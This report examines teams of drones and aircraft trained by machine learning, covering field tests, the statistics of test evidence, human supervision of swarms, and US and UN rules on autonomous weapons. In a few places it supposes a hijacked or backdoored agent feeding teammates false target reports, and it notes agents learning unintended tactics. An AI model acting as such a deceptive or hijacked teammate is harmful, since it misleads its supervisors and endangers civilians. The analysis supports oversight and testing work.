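Open water adds wind, waves and currents, and researchers have tested teams there against real opponents. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams of two uncrewed boats tried to take each other's flag and bring it home. A boat could tag an opponent that entered its side of the field, and the opponent then had to return to base. Six groups, including defence laboratories from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, played 22 games in October 2023.

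| Type of team | Games played | Average score | Average tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hand-written opponent | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Improved hand-written rules | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | under 1 | 3 |

The learned teams defended well but rarely attacked. In training, they had to make a long series of moves to earn a reward for taking a flag, so they rarely learned that attacking could earn one. They also tended to stay near the edges of the field, where wind and waves pushed several boats out of bounds. The best hand-written team followed a simple rule that both boats attack unless an opponent enters their side, in which case both go back to tag it.

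The comparison makes the learned teams look somewhat weaker than they are, because a change of venue caused errors in their configuration files. Beason and colleagues expect the difference to shrink.

People and fixed rules also kept the games safe. Every boat had to run one behaviour that brought it slowly back into the field and another that stopped it when it came too close to another boat. Human safety controllers then moved the boats apart so that play could continue. The learned teams' software did not work properly with the stopping behaviour, which shows a risk of adding a safety filter late. Beason and colleagues do not count the interventions, so the results cannot show how often a team would have collided without help.

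Crowley and colleagues found a similar gap with a two-boat team that learned by imitating 50 games played by people, not by cooperative reinforcement learning. The team won 99 of 100 simulated games against a hand-written opponent. Against the same opponent on the Charles River in Massachusetts, it won one game, drew one and lost one.

One reason was that the simulator had an invisible wall around the edge of the field. Simulated boats bounced off it, but on the river the current carried boats over the edge, and the rules then sent them back to base. The policy also switched between extreme steering commands, which made the boats weave. The researchers have since removed the wall and improved the model of the boat. They plan to add currents, delays and dropped messages to the simulator.

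Later games had three boats on each side. *The First International Maritime Capture the Flag Competition* (Dasgupta, Novitzky and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated contest whose leading entries also played on real boats. It found a trade-off between winning and safety, and a key difference between the teams was how their agents handled collisions. Ranking teams by wins alone could therefore favour one that is less safe around other vessels.

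### The X-62A

The US military has published more about Air Combat Evolution (ACE) than about any comparable attempt to move a fighter pilot agent trained by machine learning into a real aircraft. DARPA began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a series of simulated one-against-one dogfights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entrant, which used several specialised policies and another that chose among them. The winning agent beat an expert human pilot in the 2020 final, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024).

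DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in December 2022 and flew it several times over a few days. The opponents were simulated at first, but in September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes. The Debrief quotes Maryann Karlen of the Air Force Test Pilot School as saying that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

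The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take over from the agent, and it had an automatic safety trip system. The Air Force Research Laboratory says this system let developers change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between December 2022 and September 2023.

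These flights are strong evidence that a learned policy can control a fighter in close, fast manoeuvres. They provide little evidence about teamwork, because the one learned pilot had no learned teammates. The aircraft also had an easier task than a pilot in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it did not combine its agents with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

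The same work describes two programmes expected to follow ACE. DARPA's AI Reinforcements (AIR) programme is meant to study air combat with several agents that each have only a partial view, and the Air Force's VENOM programme is expected to build on ACE. Collaborative Combat Aircraft have since flown in formation, but the method that coordinates them is undisclosed. ACE therefore remains a precedent for moving one agent from the simulator to a real aircraft, and there is no public example of a learned team being moved into full-sized combat aircraft.

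### What a run of clean flights can show

Suppose a team fails in an unknown share p of flights, and each flight is an independent trial under the same conditions. The chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 flights without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1% per flight. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 300 flights without a failure would be less than 5%. The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded.

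The approximation is too pessimistic for very small n, but the exact formula also gives a high bound. Five landings out of five give a bound of 45% on the failure rate, so the drone that always reached its rover might still miss almost half the time. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 flights without a failure, or 5,000 hours in the air if each flight takes ten minutes.

Testers must count a flight by eight drones as one trial of the team, not eight, because all the drones share the same weather and software. They must also count a flight as a failure if a safety pilot takes over to prevent a collision. Otherwise, the team's safety record partly measures the pilot's skill.

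Chen and colleagues tested each layout in 300 simulated episodes, 100 for each of three random seeds. If each seed was a separate training run, a perfect score puts an upper bound of about 3% on each network's failure rate. Pooling the runs does not lower that bound for the one network that a developer installs.

### When the bound fails

The failure rate p is an average over the conditions in the tests:

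p = Σ P(c) f(c)

P(c) is how often condition c occurs, and f(c) is how often the team fails in it. Suppose a team always fails when two intruders approach in a certain pattern, and never otherwise. If the pattern occurs in one test flight in 1,000, the overall failure rate p is 0.1%, and the team has a 74% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. That rate is correct for the test flights, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can use it every time, which raises P(c) for that pattern to 1 and the failure rate to 100%.

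If a team never fails in tests against an adversary trained to beat it, the results bound its failure rate only against that adversary. None of the drone flights above included an opponent trained against the finished team. The Adversarial Minority Influence experiment, which used a hostile robot, is a rare physical test with such an opponent.

The natural environment can also change the conditions a team faces. Crowley and colleagues' team failed to win one of 100 games in the simulator, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on its rate of games not won. Even at that rate, it would have had less than a 1% chance of winning at most one of three games on the river, where conditions were different.

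Retraining also invalidates the calculation, because the new network is a different policy. If a team flies 300 clean missions but developers retrain it after every 30, the current version has flown at most 30 of them, and the bound on its failure rate is about 10%. Earlier flights still give engineers some reason for confidence if the changes were small, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much. For the same reason, the X-62A's 21 flights can't be counted as 21 trials of one policy.

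Flights can still build up evidence about a part that stays the same, such as a safety filter or the X-62A's trip system, but only the flights in which that part had to act test whether it works.

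## What can a human supervisor of a learned team control?

A supervisor can set a team's goal, area, time limit and permitted targets before launch, and can recall the team for as long as the radio link works. Approving every shot is realistic when there are few vehicles and enough time, but it becomes a formality when many targets appear within seconds. The main experiments on supervising large groups used swarms that follow written rules, so they provide little evidence about how well people can supervise a team that learned to coordinate.

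### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a weapon waits for a person's approval before each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can stop it after launch.

Recent tests and plans differ in which decisions they leave to people. Auterion (2026), a drone software company, had one operator command three armed drones against three targets at a range in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while software handled navigation, formation and guidance, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. Janes describes a similar plan for an eight-vehicle British swarm, in which AI would control the vehicles and people would decide on lethal force. In a demonstration by the company Scout AI, by contrast, someone entered a command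 phrase, and within minutes a ground vehicle had launched drones and one of them had blown up an unarmed truck, with no human intervention after the command, according to TechSpot.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" don't show how much control a person has. Someone who presses "approve" fifty times in a minute counts as in the loop, despite having little more than a second for each decision. Someone on the loop can no longer intervene once the communications link fails. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that armed forces will move people "onto the loop rather than in it", partly to save labour. One small strike drone in Ukraine typically occupies three to six people.

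### Six decisions

It is more informative to ask which decisions a person takes, and when.

| Decision | What the person needs to know | Time available | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the team was trained to do, and what its reward left out | Hours or days before launch | The team pursues its last goal |
| Area | Who and what is there, and how accurately the vehicles know their position | Before launch; minutes to redraw it | A boundary stored on board still applies, but nobody can change it |
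| Duration | How fast the situation may change, and how long the batteries last | Before launch | An onboard clock can still end the mission |
| Target class | What the software recognises, how often it errs, and what else looks similar | Before launch | The list still applies, but news of a surrender cannot reach the team |
| Release of each weapon | A current view of the target and its surroundings | Seconds to minutes per shot | No shot, unless the weapon may fire without approval |
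| Recall | That something has gone wrong, and where the vehicles are | Often seconds | The order does not arrive, so a preset rule has to replace it |

That preset rule is hard to choose because an enemy can jam the radio. Jamming can end the mission if the drones fly home after 30 seconds without contact, or remove the supervisor if they carry on. Links may also fail for only some of the drones. If two of eight turn back, the other six continue, though they may never have trained as a team of that size.

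Supervisors can save a lot of work by assigning priorities to areas instead of directing individual vehicles. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the user marks the most important regions and the vehicles divide their time among regions in proportion to priority. The researchers tried it in a DARPA field exercise but had not yet measured whether it reduces mental effort.

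A supervisor has to be able to recall the team even when its learned policy is at fault. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* compares obeying an urgent human command to a reflex, a simple and almost instant response. For a learned team, this suggests that the recall order should bypass the policy. If the order is just another input to the network, the drones will return only if they learned to do so in training.

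### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

A common estimate of the limit, called fan-out, uses two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a vehicle can work before it needs attention, and interaction time, IT, is how long that attention takes:

N = NT / IT + 1

If each drone works alone for three minutes and then needs 20 seconds of a person's attention, one person can serve 180/20 + 1 = 10 drones. If each drone needs 90 seconds, one person can serve only three. The formula assumes that requests arrive in turn, but in a battle many arrive together. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) that the limit varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that no single number applies.

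The largest field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held six exercises at army sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders from one team at the final exercise, in November 2021. That team's swarm included up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 virtual vehicles, though not all of them moved at once.

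The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and chose from a menu of tactics, such as "surveil this building". Software picked suitable vehicles, and each vehicle planned its own route. People had written the tactics, so this was not a learned team. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload, and 377 of the 12,181 estimates (about 3%) were that high.

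| Period | Vehicles | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 35 minutes in front of visitors | 91 real vehicles ready, 74 deployed | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 30 virtual vehicles added, 103 vehicles deployed | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift, high winds and failing network | Varied; 81 real and 30 virtual near the end | 6.1% |
| 18 November, two commanders sharing the area | 140 real and 50 virtual, 110 deployed | None (one commander measured) |

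Workload depended more on how often the commander had to step in than on the number of vehicles. With visitors watching, one commander issued extra orders to free vehicles that had blocked one another, instead of waiting for the vehicles to free themselves. The other reported feeling "red lined" when he or she had to pick each drone by hand. The software could assign either real or virtual drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered staff in the launch area.

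A supervisor can lose control of a team even when it isn't too large to manage, as happened during the shift on 17 November. The plan launched at 13:31, but the display received no data from the vehicles. Drones of one older model began falling almost immediately, probably because of the wind. The commander could not start recalling them until 13:37, after the data had returned.

Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!", and their results support that answer for launching and directing a swarm, with some reservations. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an earlier model for visual workload, which could not detect when a commander had too much to look at. The commanders also relied on other people to change batteries, watch for accidents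 and run the network. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of OFFSET experiments, lists five human roles.

The exercise also left out the hardest part of supervising weapons, which is judging from a blurred image whether a person is a fighter. Printed tags stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and bombs, and the vehicles' cameras could read them easily.

Hunt and colleagues tested a much simpler skill with 34 people online. Each participant watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, during which one drone vanished, and then named its colour. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more drones between clips and rose when it shrank by as much, while changes of two or four had little consistent effect. After small reductions, people often reported more effort than when the size had stayed the same, perhaps because the strain of watching the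 larger swarm persisted. In practice software would report a missing drone, so the task measures attention more than command. Still, a supervisor may find a swarm hardest to follow when it suddenly gains drones in combat, where keeping track of it matters.

### Will the supervisor notice a mistake?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports, or fails to report, without checking it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, its users caught it 59% of the time, while people without an aid caught 97% of the same events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, about 65% of responses followed it, even though accurate instruments on the same screen showed that it was wrong. Trained officers may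 do better than these students, but the students could see the evidence against the aid, and a drone operator often cannot.

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied people who directed a simulated swarm to search for targets. Delays in the link made people worse at the task, and a display that predicted the swarm's state removed this effect. The researchers also found evidence that an operator sometimes does better by waiting, because a swarm needs time to settle after an order. A supervisor who keeps correcting a swarm may therefore make it perform worse.

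That swarm followed hand-written rules, as did those of Adams and Hunt. For learned agents, the closest evidence comes from games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, in which a person plays alongside one agent. An Overcooked player learns the agent's habits by working with it, but a supervisor has to anticipate how the many agents in a team will respond to one another.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

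During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Patriot classified objects on its radar using rules that engineers had written, not rules learned from data. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

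The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The aircraft's identification signal was not working, and the crew had little other information to challenge the system's label. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A person decided to fire, but lacked the time and evidence to decide otherwise.

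In its 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition forces flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even if a system mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine correct ones. If the crew approved every alarm, almost a third of its engagements would be against friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

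### A target chosen inside a human-drawn map

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered test range in Sweden and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission and pressed the start button, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026). A pilot with a continuous link to the drone stood by but did not intervene. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone also relied on a map that a person had drawn.

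People therefore decided the goal, the area and how to value targets, while the drone decided which object to attack and when. The pilot was on the loop during the test, but the design does not need a pilot. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the developer's own account, describes a drone that can detect, rank and pursue targets without a communications link or an operator. This drone can switch to a better target without human approval. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches from there. The account names a different airframe from the press reports, so it may describe another flight.

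A weighted formula ranks the targets, using criteria that people set for the mission. Scaleout doesn't publish the weights, but a simple version shows how they can affect which target is chosen. Suppose the score is a target's value times the software's confidence in identifying it. A command vehicle worth 10 points at 60% confidence scores 6, and an engineering vehicle worth 5 points at 95% scores 4.75. The drone would attack the command vehicle, even though its identification is less certain. Whoever set the weights may not have intended that, and could have prevented it by requiring a minimum confidence, for example 90%.

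In this design, the object detector was trained, but people wrote the code that ranked targets and steered the drone. An engineer could use the flight records to work out why the drone chose its target. The drone flew alone, so the test provides no evidence about coordination. By the formula for runs of clean flights, one successful strike is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%. Scaleout itself warns that camouflage, Arctic conditions and new kinds of target can degrade detection.

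Weapons that choose a target after launch have existed for decades. InternetUA notes that Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. But radars can be detected by their transmissions, which makes them easier to specify in advance than most targets.

### Approval of each strike or limits set beforehand?

People who insist on human approval of each strike argue that the decision depends on the particular target at that moment. A truck that was carrying ammunition when the drones took off may be carrying wounded people by the time they reach it, and no list of target classes can cover every such change. *Staying in the Loop* (2016), by Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, sets out a scale of human control. At the top, a person deliberates about a target before every attack. Near the bottom,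 a person has only a short time to veto the machine's choice. Sharkey objects to the second arrangement partly because of automation bias, so this side does not count every button press as human control.

The opposing view is that people can exercise judgment earlier. Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes how armed forces already spread decisions across a long planning process. A pilot who releases a guided bomb at set coordinates may never see the target, and people exercise much of their judgment when choosing and checking those coordinates. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* similarly compares controlling a drone swarm to giving a soldier orders. The comparison is limited because a soldier can ask what an order means or refuse it.

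The speed of some decisions strengthens the case for setting limits beforehand. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes an officer with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's AI has recommended. The legal adviser has 30 of those seconds, and the article proposes a script of five questions, which leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. The article also recounts a report that Israeli personnel approved recommendations from the Lavender system after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejects that account and calls Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. In Palmas's simulated drone attack, the fastest drones arrive in under five seconds, so even a 20-second review would take too long.

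How well limits can replace approval depends on where the team operates. A rough estimate of the number of wrong targets is

wrong targets = density × area × time × e

Density is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, and e is the chance that the software mistakes one for a target. If density is 0.5, the area is 4 square kilometres, the mission lasts 2 hours and e is 2%, the expected number of wrong targets is 0.08 per mission, or one in about 12 missions. Halving both the area and the time cuts this to a quarter. In a busy town, the density could be a hundred times higher. The estimate also assumes that errors are independent, which would not hold if an enemy disguised military vehicles as ambulances or if snow made the detector misclassify vehicles.

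The Patriot incidents support the claim that rapid approval can be a formality, but they do not show that limits alone would have worked better. Patriot's rules for classifying aircraft were themselves limits that people had set in advance, and the British inquiry criticised its criteria for anti-radiation missiles as too broad. A commander can combine limits with approval, which adds protection when the person has evidence that the machine lacks and enough time to use it. Where that is impossible, a smaller area or a shorter mission adds more protection than an extra approval step.

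### What a learned team adds

A supervisor who sets limits needs to know what the team may do within them, but a learned team develops its tactics in training, so no one has specified them. A geofence would have kept OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents in their arena, but it would not have helped a supervisor predict box surfing, in which agents moved around while standing on a box. Experience with the team helps less than it would with fixed software, because each round of retraining may change the habits the supervisor has learned to predict.

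Individual corrections can also have side effects. In the two-gate game, suppose the supervisor sends the first defender south to inspect something. The second defender goes south too, as it always did in training, so the north gate stays open. The order has the same effect as a hostile teammate. Holding back one drone while a person considers its shot could also leave the others waiting for a partner that doesn't arrive. Developers could reduce this risk by including human orders, vetoes and delays in training, or by letting the supervisor choose among a few tested plans for the whole team.

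A supervisor also has difficulty telling an attack on the team from a tactic the team has learned. If one drone leaves the formation, it may be flanking the enemy, avoiding a collision or obeying someone who has taken it over. In StarCraft, units trained with QMIX learned a useful blocking tactic, and the hostile Marine learned a harmful lure. An observer who knew neither team might misread both behaviors.

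An alarm that flags unusual behaviour would help only partly. Suppose 10 flights in 1,000 include a hijacked drone, and the alarm catches nine of them but also sounds on 5% of normal flights. Only nine of its roughly 59 alarms, or 15%, are then genuine. If ignoring a hijacking does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary recall, the supervisor should recall the team whenever the chance of a hijacking exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Every alarm therefore justifies a recall, and the supervisor abandons five or six normal missions for each hijacked one recalled. Supervisors may start to ignore such an alarm, and an enemy who learns that they obey it could force a recall by provoking unusual behaviour.

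## What do military policy and international law require?

US military policy requires developers to test an autonomous weapon against an enemy that adapts to it, and to test it again after changes. A team of agents trained by reinforcement learning needs both kinds of test, but the policy does not specify what the enemy may do or how much retraining counts as a change. International law applies to an attack regardless of the technology used, so it covers these teams even though it does not mention them. States have discussed autonomous weapons for over ten years but have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

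### Which teams the US directive covers

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages its own targets. It is still autonomous if an operator can step in and stop it, but the directive then calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target group" that an operator has selected. That group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

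Learned coordination does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. If an operator selects a formation and a team of drones works out which drone attacks which tank, the team can still be semi-autonomous, because the directive lets semi-autonomous weapons prioritise selected targets and time their own shots. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A team trained to chase scattered targets would probably search for them unless something stopped it.

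The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms, so it does not cover software agents that defend a network, like those in the CAGE challenges. An unarmed scout that finds targets for armed teammates is harder to classify. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which is one or more weapons together with the equipment and people they need. That definition could cover a whole team, including the scout. If officials instead assess each drone as a separate system, every drone could pass even though the team fails, as happens with two gate defenders who both learned to go north.

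### Human judgment and senior approval

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text is less strict, and allows a weapon with the necessary approvals to attack without further human input. In that case, a commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, duration and targets.

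The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Every weapon in a team must do this, including one that has lost its radio link.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests covered possible enemy actions and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

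Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks and engage only objects. A learned team that shot down incoming drones under these conditions could therefore reach the field without senior review, though it would still need testing. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements.

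The directive does not specify whether a retrained team needs new approval. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Retraining may change every weight and the team's convention without changing the training algorithm or the network's structure. If officials count that as a substantial difference, a team retrained every month would need two new senior approvals each month; otherwise, it could change its tactics completely under an old approval.

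### Testing and retesting

Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing a learned team only against StarCraft's built-in opponent, or against the attacking drones that fly preset routes in Palmas's simulation, would not meet this standard. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", a description that fits box surfing and the conventions that teams form in training.

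The directive's definition of failure covers most of the attacks on learned teams. The causes it lists include jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. An enemy could use the last of these to plant a backdoor. But the directive doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or a number of trials, and it leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research.

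After the first operational tests, developers must check that further changes have not degraded "critical safety features". They must also test each new or revised operating state, meaning one or more values that describe the system's status. Changes in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

These rules suit software with a short list of modes, such as "search", "attack" and "return". A team of eight drones with five modes each has 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. A recurrent network also has an internal memory of many continuous numbers, so nobody can list all its states. The team might adopt a new tactic while its geofence works exactly as before, and a check limited to safety features would not reveal the change.

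The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms using new data. It encourages automated testing in simulation, which could compare the old and retrained teams across thousands of missions before the retrained team flies.

### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which calls for faster use of AI in intelligence and warfare. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. No updated text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the latest available and any changes from the review are unknown.

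Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the Pentagon might rush out a policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He said that version was written to adapt to new technology and that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. For teams of agents trained by reinforcement learning, how the update treats retraining would matter more than a new definition of autonomy.

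Congress may write some of these duties into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June in its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would turn the existing senior review into a legal requirement. It would also require:

- supervision by human operators, and ways to intervene or end an attack
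- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a central database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The database could be especially useful for learned teams, since any one unit may see too few coordination failures to recognise a pattern. Two of the other provisions are harder to apply. One person cannot fly eight drones by hand, so the fail-safe would need to put the whole team into a simple, tested mode. Developers can record each agent's observations and value estimates, but these records do not show why the team divided its targets as it did.

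The committee's draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, a proposal that predates Hegseth's announcement of the Autonomous Warfare Command. The House committee's version is less specific and would require the Pentagon to update the directive itself, taking many of the same issues into account. The Senate bill had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it, before the September deadline. Its provisions become law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

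### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify a target and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

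A team can break these rules through poor coordination even if each member identifies its target correctly. Suppose two drones select the same rocket launcher beside an occupied house. Destroying the launcher might justify the risk to the people in the house. Once the first drone has destroyed it, though, a second strike brings no military advantage, and any expected harm to civilians is excessive. A jammed radio may prevent the second drone from receiving word of the first strike in time. Developers could require a drone to hold its fire when it cannot confirm that its target is still intact.

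False messages create a similar problem for distinction. A hostile teammate might report an ambulance as a missile truck, and the other drones might attack it without checking. The duties still fall on people and states, so a commander who launches the team needs to know how it responds to false reports as well as how often its cameras make mistakes.

### Reviewing a weapon before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to review each new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the armed forces acquire or modify an autonomous weapon.

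Reviewers of a conventional bomb can study its blast and accuracy, but the effects of a team trained with reinforcement learning depend on how the team behaves. Reviewers therefore need test results for the conditions in which commanders plan to use the team, including results from tests where some members are missing or deceived. A review of a single drone would not cover these cases.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and it is unsettled whether a retrained network counts as new. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), recommends a review whenever a modification significantly changes a weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. Retraining that changed which drone attacks which target could meet that test. However, the recommendation is not binding, and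 the group replaced this draft with a final text in September 2026.

### The UN talks

The experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, they adopted a set of elements for a possible future instrument. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group's chair says these elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone.

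The UN description depends on what a system can do. The chair explained on the group's last day that a system's purpose and main function are irrelevant, according to a UN transcript. US policy gives more weight to intended use. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly complete a mission alone, although their operators make the final decision to attack. A team trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning and used this way might be semi-autonomous under the US directive and still fit the UN description.

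The December 2025 draft also recommended limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks. Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. Drones that keep learning in flight, as the Luxembourg researchers want theirs to do, could conflict with this clause. Retraining drones between missions would not conflict with it, although the retrained team might need a legal review.

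The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by 2026, but ThePrint reported that the group's chair had already called that deadline unrealistic.

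The US and Chinese presidents also discussed military AI in Shenzhen that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. In its account, China called for AI to stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Neither Bessent nor China specified which decisions people must make, so their statements leave open whether a commander may set limits in advance and let a team choose its targets.

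### Would a treaty help?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that existing law needs specific additions. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) states that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine may fail to recognise that a fighter is wounded or surrendering. The other would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus carrying troops, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose, and it may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

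Many governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots lists 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes these states as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way.

Russia replies that humanitarian law already applies in full and that states should choose their own methods of human control. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. The United States favours voluntary norms. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, rejects any reading of the new text that requires constant human control or sharing source code and training data.

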